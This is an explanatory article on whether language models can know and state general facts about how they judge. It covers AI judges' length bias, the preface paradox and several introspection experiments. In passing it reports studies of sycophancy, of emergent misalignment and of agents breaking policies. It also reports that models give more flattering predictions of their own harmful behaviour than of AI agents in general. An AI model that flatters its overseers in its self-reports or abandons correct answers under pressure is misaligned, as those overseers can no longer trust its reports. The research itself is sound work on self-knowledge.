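# Can an AI system understand the general nature of its task and the limits of its own judgement?

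## General and case-by-case knowledge of one's own judging

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It can answer questions, write code and act as a judge. To use it as a judge, someone shows it two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Its verdicts may decide which answer a customer sees or which answers are used to train another model. People who rely on these verdicts want to know where the model goes wrong, and asking it would be the easiest way to find out.

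People disagree about whether an AI system's account of its own judging would be worth anything. Some researchers hold that models can learn and state general facts about how they decide. Others think that models only know what AI models in general are like, or that a model has to infer its own habits from evidence, much as an onlooker would. Still others argue on philosophical grounds that no machine could understand its own judging at all. Most of this dispute is about what a system can do with information about itself, so people can make much progress on it without settling whether the system is conscious.

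### What happens inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes these probabilities using its weights, a huge set of numbers fixed during training. For each input, it also computes new numbers, called activations, which pass through a stack of layers. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes two places where researchers look for signs that an answer will be wrong. One is the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next (4,096 of them in LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from Meta). The other is the confidence score, the probability that the model gives to its next token.

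Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights to make the example outputs more probable. The examples don't have to state what they have in common. For instance, fine-tuning on ten thousand polite replies makes a model more polite even if the word "polite" never appears in them.

Many models also write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer and looks like a record of the model's reasons. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for training models to be consistent with themselves, point out that a chain of thought is not guaranteed to be faithful, that is, to match how the model actually decides.

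### A judge that errs in one direction

Here is an invented example. A judging model compares 1,000 pairs of answers and picks the better one in 900 of them. Its 100 errors fall very unevenly:

| Pairs | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is worse | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Longer answer is better | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

(The numbers are made up, though researchers have documented biases of this sort in real judging models.)

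Case-level self-knowledge is information about one judgement. For example, a model might give only 60% confidence in its verdict on the 417th pair. General self-knowledge is a represented fact about how the system decides across many cases, including cases it has not seen. The model might output, for instance, "I go wrong mostly when the longer answer is worse."

A model can be well calibrated overall without knowing which of its judgements are less reliable. For example, a model that reports 90% confidence on every pair and is right on exactly 90% of them is well calibrated by the usual definition. Yet it could be right on 60% of one group and 97.5% of the other, and its reports would not reveal the difference. A better model might report lower confidence only on the pairs where answer length misleads it. Someone could then discover the bias by plotting its confidence against answer length,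 but the model itself would not have discovered it unless some process inside it combined its confidence reports across pairs.

The general fact helps the model predict its errors. Suppose the next 1,000 pairs come from a field full of padded writing, where the longer answer is worse half the time. If the error rates carry over, the model should predict about 200 errors in one half and 12 or 13 in the other, for an accuracy of about 79%. It can calculate this before judging any of the new pairs. A model using only its overall accuracy would predict 100 errors, less than half as many.

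The model can also use the general fact to change its policy. When it judges a pair, it knows which answer it is about to pick, but not whether the longer answer is worse. In the counts above, it picks the longer answer 860 times and is wrong in 80 of them (9.3%), and it picks the shorter answer 140 times and is wrong in 20 (14.3%). Its verdicts for longer answers are therefore more reliable, and distrusting them all would be a mistake. A more sensible policy is to require a clear margin before a longer answer wins, or to send a person the close calls that went to the longer answer. The model can learn the direction of the correction from the general fact, but it needs case-level information, namely its doubt about a particular pair, to know where to apply it.

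Pres and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction in their classification of self-descriptions. "I am more confident on x1 than x2" compares particular inputs, whereas "My accuracy on math questions is ~70%" pools many of them. They also note that a model cannot compute by itself whether its answers were correct, so any description of its accuracy requires an outside source of truth. The example judge could in principle learn from its verdicts alone that it *favours* long answers, but it would need an answer key, or a good substitute, to learn that it *overrates* them.

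### Confidence in each judgement, doubt about the whole

It seems odd for a judge to stand by each of its verdicts while also believing that many of them are wrong. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagined an author who believes every statement in his new book. Because readers found errors in his earlier books, he also believes, and writes in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

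Makinson tentatively proposed separating the claim that each belief is rational from the claim that the whole set is rational. The author's case establishes only that each belief is. Makinson conceded the unwelcome consequence that the author must change something if he wants a rational set of beliefs. Decades later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson blamed the rule that lets a reasoner join separate conclusions into one. He called that rule unreliable for uncertain inference and tried to keep part of it as a "lossy" rule.

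If a reasoner gives each of 1,000 independent claims a 99% chance of being true, it should expect 10 of them to be false. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^1000, which is about 0.004%, or one in 23,000. The reasoner can therefore be 99% sure of each claim and almost certain that some are false, and its probabilities will still be consistent.

The expected number of errors is 10 whether or not the claims are independent, but the chance of no errors depends on independence. If the 1,000 claims were either all right or all wrong together, that chance would be 99%. The example judge's errors share a cause, so they lie somewhere between full independence and this extreme.

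Kim, in *This paper surely contains some errors*, argues that a responsible author has no right to believe outright the preface's claim that the book contains errors. Kim observes that authors hardly ever state this flatly, and instead write that there are "surely" or "undoubtedly" some errors. On Kim's analysis, such words point to evidence that the author does not yet have and could not specify. This objection is fair when the author has only modesty to go on. It is much weaker when someone has counted the judge's errors, and it does not affect the arithmetic, which uses probabilities and does not depend on what the author believes outright.

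The preface belief is general, but it is thin. It tells the reader that errors exist and gives no clue where they are. "I can make mistakes" is the same sort of statement, true of every language model, and a program with no information about itself at all could print it. "I go wrong mostly when the longer answer is worse" could easily have been false, which makes it a much better thing to test. (Whether there are limits in principle to what a machine could establish about itself is another matter, which turns on formal results in logic.)

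### Knowledge and experience in psychology

In 1979 the American developmental psychologist John Flavell drew a similar distinction between metacognitive knowledge and metacognitive experience. Metacognitive knowledge consists of stored beliefs about people as thinkers, about tasks and about strategies, such as a child's belief that she is better at arithmetic than at spelling. A metacognitive experience happens during thinking, such as the sudden feeling that you have not understood what somebody just told you. Flavell thought that such experiences could add to the stored knowledge or revise it, a step that the example judge may lack.

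The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) uses both of Flavell's terms alongside a third, metacognitive regulation, which covers planning, choosing a strategy and evaluating how it went. The judge's general fact about length would count as metacognitive knowledge, and its new policy as regulation. Its doubt about pair 417 corresponds to metacognitive experience, though in people "experience" refers to something felt. For the judge, it means only a signal that accompanies one verdict and bears on whether that verdict is right.

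Liu and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and that the findings conflict. Some researchers observe reflective behaviour that resembles human metacognition, while others conclude that models are still far from giving effective confidence judgements. The standard tools can also miss gaps in general self-knowledge. A prominent measure from psychology scores how well a subject's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, then divides that score by how good the subject is at the task. This is a sensible measure of case-level self-knowledge, but a subject could get a perfect score and be unable to state a single general fact about its own errors.

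### Following a rule and representing it

A system can follow a general rule without representing that it does so. For example, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised these and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call "grokking".

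Nanda and colleagues then examined the inside of the network to find the rule it uses. The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations and reads the answer from the final position, using five different frequencies at once. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed those frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% instead.

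That is about as strong as evidence for a general rule gets, and the rule covers pairs that weren't in the training data. But the network's only output is a number from 0 to 112. Nothing in the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered represents the fact that the network adds by rotation, and the network can add without representing it. A judge's preference for long answers could similarly affect every verdict without being represented anywhere in the judge.

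Two more terms help here. A first-order representation is about the task or the world. A second-order representation is about the system's own representations or processing. This distinction cuts across the one between single cases and general facts:

| | One case | General |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | "Answer A is longer than answer B." | "Longer answers are usually better." |
| Second-order | "My verdict on this pair is shaky." | "I go wrong mostly when the longer answer is worse." |

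The top right cell is the difficult one. A judge may represent that longer answers are usually better and repeatedly act on this, but that is a belief about answers, not about its own judging. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, similarly defines introspection to require that a model's report of its state come from a representation of that state. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might say "I am thinking about love" without any self-recognition, simply because it was already inclined to produce that word. Lindsey adds that directly demonstrating a representation of the state itself is hard and that his own experiments do not do so.

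Philosophers also speak of privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs does not have. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this measurable in *Looking Inward*. They define a model as knowing a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model that has the first model's training data does not. One example is "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the training data contained a lot of negative feedback on multiplication, the statement is probably not introspective, because another model could draw the same conclusion from the data. Without such feedback, it could be introspective. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) uses a harder test, in which a model must predict itself better than a second model with nearly identical internal knowledge can predict it.

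A judge can gain general self-knowledge without privileged access. If someone shows it the table of its errors, it can learn the fact about length just as anyone else can. People learn a good deal about themselves this way too, often from what others tell them. Whether models have any other way to learn about themselves is one of the main points in dispute.

### Three meanings of "pattern-matching"

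A common objection to a model's account of itself is that the model is only matching patterns in outputs. This objection can mean at least three things, and an experiment that rules out one may not rule out the others.

A model's general statement about its own judging may only repeat text about AI. Researchers have published work on AI judges' bias towards long answers, so a model may well have read about it. "I tend to favour longer answers" could then be a correct guess about AI judges that happens to fit this one. Lindsey gives a clearer example, in which a model may accurately call itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives this as the likely reason that models' self-descriptions are so generic.

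A model can also predict its own errors from cues in the input. Seo and colleagues separate question-side information, which any model could extract from the question, from model-side information, such as whether this particular model has the fact it needs. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a program that flags every history question will predict the model's errors fairly well without using any information about what the model has stored. Yes-or-no questions create a similar shortcut, since guessing gets half of them right. Seo and colleagues even find the problem in a test set built to measure self-knowledge, which labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable regardless of what the respondent knows. They correct for this by estimating how well question-side information predicts correctness alone and subtracting that from the total. *Masked by Consensus*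 (2026) addresses the same problem by testing whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than other models' activations do.

The remaining possibility is that the model reads its own earlier output. After fifty verdicts in one conversation, the example judge can see that it chose the longer answer 43 times and report that it seems to prefer long answers. The statement would be true, general and useful, but a person reading the transcript could have made it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests for this with sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model writes a sentence and then judges whether its own temperature was high or low, and other models make the same judgement from the same prompt and sentence. If the model that wrote the sentence does no better than the others, it is probably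 judging from the text alone. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) rules this out by scoring only the first token of the model's reply, when the model has none of its reply to read yet.

### The reversal test

An experiment could test all three by fine-tuning the example judge to favour *short* answers and checking whether its description of itself changes.

The training examples would be plain verdicts in which the shorter answer tends to win, with no mention of length. The experimenter would then run the judge on new pairs to check that its errors now cluster where the shorter answer is worse. This check is needed because fine-tuning can have side effects. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that training four models on records of their own behaviour shifted the behaviour itself. Finally, the experimenter would start a new conversation and, before the judge has compared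 anything, ask it what kind of pair it gets wrong.

If the judge still says that it favours long answers, it is probably repeating what people write about AI judges. If it now says that it favours short answers, that explanation looks poor. The new conversation also contains no pairs or earlier verdicts from which it could infer its preference. The description has changed because the way of deciding changed. This dependence is the core of what Lindsey calls grounding, which means that if the internal state had been different, the description would have been different too.

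A judge could still pass the test without the self-knowledge it is meant to detect. The training may have taught it that short answers are *better*, a first-order belief that it rewords as "I prefer short answers" when asked, so the experimenter should ask about its errors rather than its tastes. The training may also have changed how it talks about AI judges in general, so the experimenter should ask about other judges as well. A copy of the judge given the same amount of fine-tuning on verdicts with no length pattern should still describe itself as it did before.

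Real experiments have come close to this. Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by further fine-tuning and found that it then predicted its new behaviour, but the predictions were case-level because each concerned a single prompt (would your output be an even number?). *Self-Interpretability* (2025) comes closer. The researchers fine-tuned models to choose on behalf of invented agents, such as Macbeth picking an apartment, and asked them a question about a general fact, namely how heavily each attribute weighed in the choice.

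A pass would also not show whether the judge can describe leanings that nobody installed on purpose. *The Quine Test* (2026) had models write descriptions of themselves and checked whether a second model, given the description, would make the same choices on 110 forced-choice items. When an explicit policy had installed the preferences, the description reproduced them almost as well as the policy text did. On average, no form of description the researchers tried reproduced the preferences that models already had, and the experiment does not isolate why. So the experimenter should ask the original judge the same question before any retraining and compare its reply with the 80 errors and the 20.

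## The view that models can learn and state general facts about how they decide

Some researchers think that training can teach a model a general fact about how it decides, even if the training never mentions that fact, and that the model can then state it. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments built like the reversal test, in which a model learns a rule from individual decisions and has to state it in a new conversation. None of the fine-tuning examples contains the answer, so a model that answers correctly must have combined information from thousands of examples that each reveal very little.

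### Rules that no example states

Fine-tuning can teach a model to state a general fact that its training examples only imply, though the clearest demonstration doesn't involve facts about the model itself. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the distances between well-known cities and Paris, which they called only "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from Paris, so the model couldn't identify it from a close neighbour. In a new conversation, they then asked which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there. The model answered such questions correctly more often than the baseline. In other tasks, models that had seen only single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models that had seen only pairs of numbers could define the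 function linking them.

Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. The examples are "out of context" because they are not in the prompt when the model is asked the question. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. They infer that the model probably learned the hidden fact during fine-tuning, rather than working it out from remembered examples when it answered. They also call the ability unreliable, and the model never learned some of the functions.

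"City 50337 is Paris" is a first-order fact, but one of the tasks came a little closer to self-knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned a model to respond to a number sometimes by subtracting one and sometimes by tripling it, without naming either function, and then asked it to list the functions it could compute in this task. The model had no label like "City 50337" to attach the fact to, so the closest thing to a subject was its own way of answering.

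Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested whether a model could state the rules it used to classify text, and found that it rarely could. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to label strings of five words as true or false by a simple rule, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". It learned ten such rules to over 90% accuracy, even on inputs that the researchers had altered to trip it up. They then asked it 200 times to state a rule it had learned, and it was never right. After further fine-tuning on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten rules and above 15% on only one.

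GPT-4 did much better in the same study, stating the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three kinds of rule it followed best. But in that version of the test, the prompt included the labelled examples, so any reader could have worked out the rule. GPT-3's failure is more informative because the model could follow a rule that fits in a short English sentence but could not state it.

### Models that describe their own leanings

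Later models have done better on the harder version, in which the model can't see the examples when it answers. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour that all showed the same tendency, such as taking risks. As Lindsey recounts, when they asked such a model to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". *Self-Interpretability*, by Plunkett, Morris, Reddy and Morales, builds on this experiment. It points out that nothing in the conversation hinted at the tendency and that the fine-tuning data never described the models as risk-seeking. It also notes that the design doesn't rule out that the training which made the models take risks separately made them *say* that they take risks.

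In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the activations just before the model produced its output. This was enough to make the model both choose risky options and describe itself as risk-taking. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models know their tendencies partly through an introspective mechanism.

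Another explanation, which credits the model with less self-knowledge, fits equally well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the concept of risk and uses it for many purposes, and that training only pushes the activations towards that concept. This would make the model choose the riskier lottery. It would also make "risk-seeking" a likely answer to a question about itself, much as the stimulated model in Lindsey's example says "love" without recognising anything. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask the model about other people's attitudes to risk. If it describes everyone as risk-seeking after training, it has not learned much about itself.

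The self-descriptions do at least change when behaviour changes. *Emergent misalignment* is a side effect of narrow fine-tuning in which a model becomes broadly harmful. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that such models describe themselves as more harmful, with no examples in the conversation, and that their self-descriptions move back when further training repairs the behaviour. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia. It was weaker and less consistent in models fine-tuned on code, which often gave random or irrelevant replies. This resembles the reversal test run in both directions. But "harmful" is a very broad label, and a model that has adopted a villain's manner in general will probably use it when describing itself too.

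### Five numbers are harder to guess than one word

Plunkett and colleagues wanted a self-description too detailed to come from a general drift in tone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to choose on behalf of 100 invented agents. Macbeth chose between flats, Thor between refrigerators, and so on. Each pair of options differed on five attributes, and each agent had five weights, which the researchers drew at random between −100 and +100. The agent gives an option x the score

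U(x) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅, where sᵢ = (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

and takes the option with the higher score. Here wᵢ is the agent's weight on attribute i, and sᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that the lowest value in the range becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Without the rescaling, an attribute that comes in large numbers, such as floor area, would swamp one that comes in small numbers, such as ceiling height.

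Suppose that Macbeth has to choose between these two flats (the numbers are invented):

| Attribute | Range | Weight | Flat A | Scaled | Points | Flat B | Scaled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 40–140 m² | −60 | 120 | 0.8 | −48 | 60 | 0.2 | −12 |
| Ceiling height | 2.2–4.2 m | +100 | 2.6 | 0.2 | +20 | 3.6 | 0.7 | +70 |
| Walkability | 0–100 | +30 | 90 | 0.9 | +27 | 50 | 0.5 | +15 |
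| Street noise | 30–80 dB | +45 | 40 | 0.2 | +9 | 70 | 0.8 | +36 |
| Age of building | 0–100 years | −20 | 10 | 0.1 | −2 | 60 | 0.6 | −12 |
| Total | | | | | **6** | | | **97** |

Macbeth chooses flat B, which scores 97 points to flat A's 6, because this Macbeth dislikes space and enjoys noise. Most people would choose flat A, which is twice as big, quieter, newer and better placed for walking. Its only disadvantage is its lower ceilings. The training example contains the two descriptions and the answer "B", but not the reason for the choice. The training data contained 50 such choices for each agent, 5,000 in all, and none of the weights.

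To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each agent and fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here finds the five weights that make the observed choices most probable. One choice is weak evidence, because taking flat B would also make sense for someone who cares only about ceilings, or only about noise. Fifty choices between different mixtures narrow the possibilities a good deal. The recovered weights correlated with the ones the researchers had drawn at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, so the models had mostly learned to choose as intended.

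The researchers then asked the model about its own decisions. In a new conversation, it saw a pair of options and had to state, from −100 to +100, how heavily it weighted each attribute, without revealing its choice. The researchers asked ten times per agent and averaged the replies. They compared these stated weights with the weights behind the model's actual choices. This is the right comparison because a model that had mislearned Macbeth's tastes should report the weights it actually learned.

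| Correlation with the weights behind the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stated by the original model, before any fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| Weights stated after fine-tuning on choices alone | .54 | .50 |
| Weights stated after further training in self-report | .74 | .75 |

The middle row is strong evidence because the researchers drew each weight at random. A model that relied on common sense would guess that Macbeth likes space and dislikes noise, but with random weights such a guess is wrong as often as it is right. Common sense could still help a little if fine-tuning had not fully replaced the model's ordinary preferences, because a common-sense report would then partly match the model's choices. The top row addresses this possibility, since the original models had the same common sense without the fine-tuning, and their answers were close to useless.

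The models also could not have inferred their preferences from their own earlier choices, because the choices and the reports were always in separate conversations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are sceptical of most claims that models can introspect, but they call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind.

A correlation of .54 is only moderate. The stated weights account for about 29% (.54 squared) of the variation in the real ones, so anyone relying on a single stated weight would often be misled. People aren't perfect at this either, and the highest figure Plunkett and colleagues cite for them is about .80.

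For the example judge, a preference for long answers would be one more weight in a formula like Macbeth's. The experiment suggests that a model could learn to report such a weight without anyone telling it about the weight.

### Training a model to report, and how far the training carries

The bottom row of the table comes from a second round of fine-tuning. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the agents, using the weights originally drawn as the correct answers, and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Macbeth's weights carry no information about Thor's, so the models can't have learned the answers for the second group from the first. The training must have made them better at using something they already had. A model that stated the originally drawn weights perfectly would have scored .84 or .87, so .74 and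 .75 are close to what this training could be expected to achieve.

Plunkett and colleagues then tested whether the improvement extends to preferences they had not trained into the models. They measured how the models weighted attributes when making choices for 100 agents who had appeared in none of the training, such as Jean Valjean selecting a breakfast cereal. Before the training in self-report, stated and actual weights correlated at .46 for GPT-4o and .40 for GPT-4o-mini. Afterwards, the correlations were .71 and .70.

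For holders of this view, that is the most exciting number in the paper, because most of what people want to know about a model is not something they put there. But the design is also weakest here, because these weights are no longer random. They reflect the model's own ideas about what Valjean would like, and a second model with similar ideas might guess them without any access to the first. The training may only have taught the models to turn common-sense guesses into better numbers. This could be checked by giving another model the same training and having it predict the first model's weights, as Binder and colleagues did for single answers.

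Two other findings make it harder to be confident about models' accounts of preferences that nobody installed. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared the attributes that models name as important with the attributes that their choices point to. In a hospital setting with six attributes, a reconstruction from past choices agreed with new choices 84.7% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 89.0% for Qwen3-14B. The attributes that the models named directly matched those in the reconstruction only 64.4% and 56.0% of the time. In a drug setting, the researchers removed or evened out the evidence on one attribute at a time to see which changes flipped the choice. The models' accounts of themselves were somewhat informative, but where they disagreed with the reconstruction, the reconstruction more often picked out the attribute that mattered more.

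The kind of training also matters. *Strangers to Themselves* found that training a model to predict its answers to individual prompts did not improve its knowledge of how it tends to behave across situations. Plunkett and colleagues instead trained models on general facts about how they decide, and the models then reported such facts more accurately.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts from the premise that untrained self-awareness of this sort is unreliable, and trains models to report the behaviours they have picked up from fine-tuning. It claims much broader generalisation to unfamiliar behaviours than earlier work, but leaves open whether the reports draw on privileged access. Singh and colleagues caution that any such training may install a new mechanism for the task, and so show what researchers can induce in a model rather than what was there before. This is a good objection to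 the claim that models already have self-knowledge. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that they can learn it, because someone who wants an AI judge to report its biases will not much mind where the ability came from.

### Repeats and failures in 2026

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of openly available models, as groundwork for a study of whether choices and reports share a cause. Every size they tried, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well. Only the largest began to report the installed weights accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did worse than guessing, since their stated weights ran *opposite* to the ones they used, and nobody has explained why. (Plunkett worked on both papers, so this is not a fully independent replication.)

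Size alone can't explain the results, because the GPT-3 model that failed completely in 2024 had 175 billion parameters. But the result does show that learning a preference and being able to state it are different abilities, so a developer can't assume that a model with one also has the other.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports a clearer failure. After the researchers fine-tuned a model to avoid certain ingredients, its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing its constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Its score on third-person knowledge also fell, from 93% to 36%. A second method, which rewarded avoidance directly, reached the same compliance and damaged both abilities further. The researchers attribute this second result to the model learning to suppress certain words wherever they might occur.

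This problem seems likely to arise with any rule of the form "never mention X", because a model has to mention X to state the rule. It didn't arise with Macbeth's weights, because the prompt named the attributes and the model only had to supply numbers. The failure was also specific to listing. The model's verbal reports about which ingredients it would avoid were more accurate than a probe, a small program that reads the answer off a model's activations. A model's apparent self-knowledge can evidently depend a lot on how somebody asks.

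### Explaining the computation itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, looked more closely at models' internal workings. One of their experiments used multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. They ran Qwen3-8B on many of these questions with and without the hint to see whether the hint changed its answer. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict the outcomes, and trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the same outcomes for Qwen.

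The trained copy of Qwen got 83.4% of its predictions exactly right, against 58.1% for Llama. Untrained Qwen got only 8.9% right. It predicted that the hint had changed its answer in just 8.6% of cases, though the researchers had arranged for hints to make a difference in about half.

In another experiment, the researchers interrupted the model as it completed "Paris is the capital of", swapped in activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the output changed, and to what. The trained copy of Qwen predicted the result exactly in 64.0% of cases, and Llama in 54.1%. Li and colleagues also had models describe in words what kind of input, such as "city names", activates a given feature, meaning a particular direction in the activations. Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen did. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final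 score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. Singh and colleagues reply that this follows from the architecture. They argue that a model computes in its own internal representations, which another model has to learn to translate before it can explain anything, so the other model will naturally do worse. Some of the results support this argument: Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, described Llama-3.1-8B's features just as well as Llama-3.1-8B did.

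The reply works less well for the hints, where the question comes as ordinary text and needs no translation. Qwen's lead over Llama was also widest there. But the trained copy could have succeeded there by working out what it would answer with and without the hint, and comparing the two.

The two sides largely agree on the underlying fact but define introspection differently. *Introspective Interpretability*, a separate essay by Belinda Li, argues that a model should be able to explain itself better than an outsider with equal resources because it has direct access to its own computations. Li counts a model as introspective if it has that advantage and its descriptions change together with its behaviour. Singh and colleagues set a stronger condition, that the model must represent its own states, which accuracy alone cannot establish.

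These experiments are less direct evidence of general self-knowledge than the one with Macbeth's flats. Predictions about hints concern one question at a time. Descriptions of features are general, but they describe a component, and a list of them falls well short of a statement such as "I go wrong mostly when the longer answer is worse". Li and colleagues also trained one copy of a model to explain another that they left unchanged, which they say is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. Belinda Li's essay lists as an open problem that training a model to explain itself may change how it behaves, which would make the explanations it has just learned out of date.

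### Stored knowledge and live observation

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. As a side effect, fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have disposed the model to state Macbeth's weights when asked, without the model inspecting anything. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may retrieve a stored fact about itself rather than monitor the process that produces a decision. They add that the experiment concerns lasting traits, not the computation behind any single choice.

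This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what a model is doing right now, but it matters much less for general self-knowledge. A woman who knows that she is a poor speller can recall that fact without watching herself spell, and it still counts as self-knowledge. Flavell defines metacognitive knowledge as stored beliefs. A judge that had stored "I favour long answers" and could state it before seeing any pair would know the kind of fact that this view says models can learn.

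Stored self-knowledge can become outdated, though. A person whose spelling improves after a course will be wrong about it if she keeps her old opinion. The changes in some models' self-descriptions after realignment suggest that further fine-tuning can update this knowledge along with the behaviour. But the Qwen results show that behaviour can also change without a matching change in the self-description. If a judge's leaning shifted for some other reason, such as an unusual prompt, a stored description might not reflect the shift at all.

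The stored fact may be about the person the model is choosing for. The models in *Self-Interpretability* always chose on behalf of somebody. "Macbeth likes high ceilings" is a belief about Macbeth, just as "City 50337 is Paris" is a belief about a city. A model that held the belief about Macbeth could use it both to choose for him and to report how much weight each attribute received. Although the prompt asks how heavily "you" weighted each attribute, the model could answer correctly without representing its own deciding. The belief could therefore belong in the cell for general first-order beliefs in the previous section's table of representations.

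Risk-seeking models avoid this problem because they choose for themselves, but their answer is a single word that a push towards the concept of risk could produce. An experiment could combine the strengths of both approaches by fine-tuning a model to make its own choices using random weights, without attributing them to a character. It would then ask the model for the weights and, as in the reversal test, ask separately about other models.

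## The view that models know only what AI models in general are like

Researchers who doubt that models know much about themselves test this mainly by asking a model about other models as well as about itself. They accept that a model's statements about itself are often true. They explain this by saying that models have learned a great deal from text about AI and have a good sense of which questions are hard, and that most of this knowledge applies to every model.

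This view is easy to test. If a model's description of itself comes from general knowledge about AI, the description should fit other models about as well as it fits the model that gave it.

### Descriptions that fit every model

The broadest test is *Strangers to Themselves*, in which Blandfort and Pawar studied 12 models on nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measures sycophancy. After a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the researchers push back and record whether it abandons its answer. Repeating this across many academic subjects gives each model a rate for every subject. The model then predicts its own rates, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

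When the models had only a description of the situation, this correlation was .04, which is practically nothing. It rose to .24 when the researchers showed them the exact test questions. But other ways of predicting the same behaviour did at least as well:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | .24 |
| The same model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | .28 |
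| Other models, each asked about itself, averaged | .35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | .53 |

(In the first three rows, the models saw the exact test questions.)

Some of the lead in the third row probably comes from averaging, which cancels the errors of individual models. The fairest comparison is therefore the one in which Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's predictions against every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated at .27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at .25 with the behaviour of the others.

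The word "you" did lower models' predictions on tests where a high rate is harmful. The rates they gave for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. Someone who wants to know how badly a model might behave would therefore do better to ask it about AI agents in general, because those predictions are equally accurate and less flattering.

If all the models behaved alike, there would be nothing private for them to know, and these results would be uninteresting. On some tests this was nearly true. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only 4% of the reliable variation in how well a model does across academic subjects is specific to that model. But the figure is about 97% for some tests of whether an AI agent breaks the policies it is supposed to follow. Even there, models that saw the test items predicted their own behaviour at only .11 and .22. (They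 saw only the opening of what could be a long interaction, which made the task harder.)

### Judgements about sentences

It is hard to check a model's account of its internal state without some independent measure of that state. Song, Hu and Mahowald found one for *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which anyone with access to the model's outputs can calculate by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Take the pair "The keys are missing" and "The keys is missing". A model that has learned English grammar should find the first one more probable. Its direct preference is

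ΔDirect = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence).

If the first sentence is 20 times as probable as the second, ΔDirect is about 3.0 with natural logarithms.

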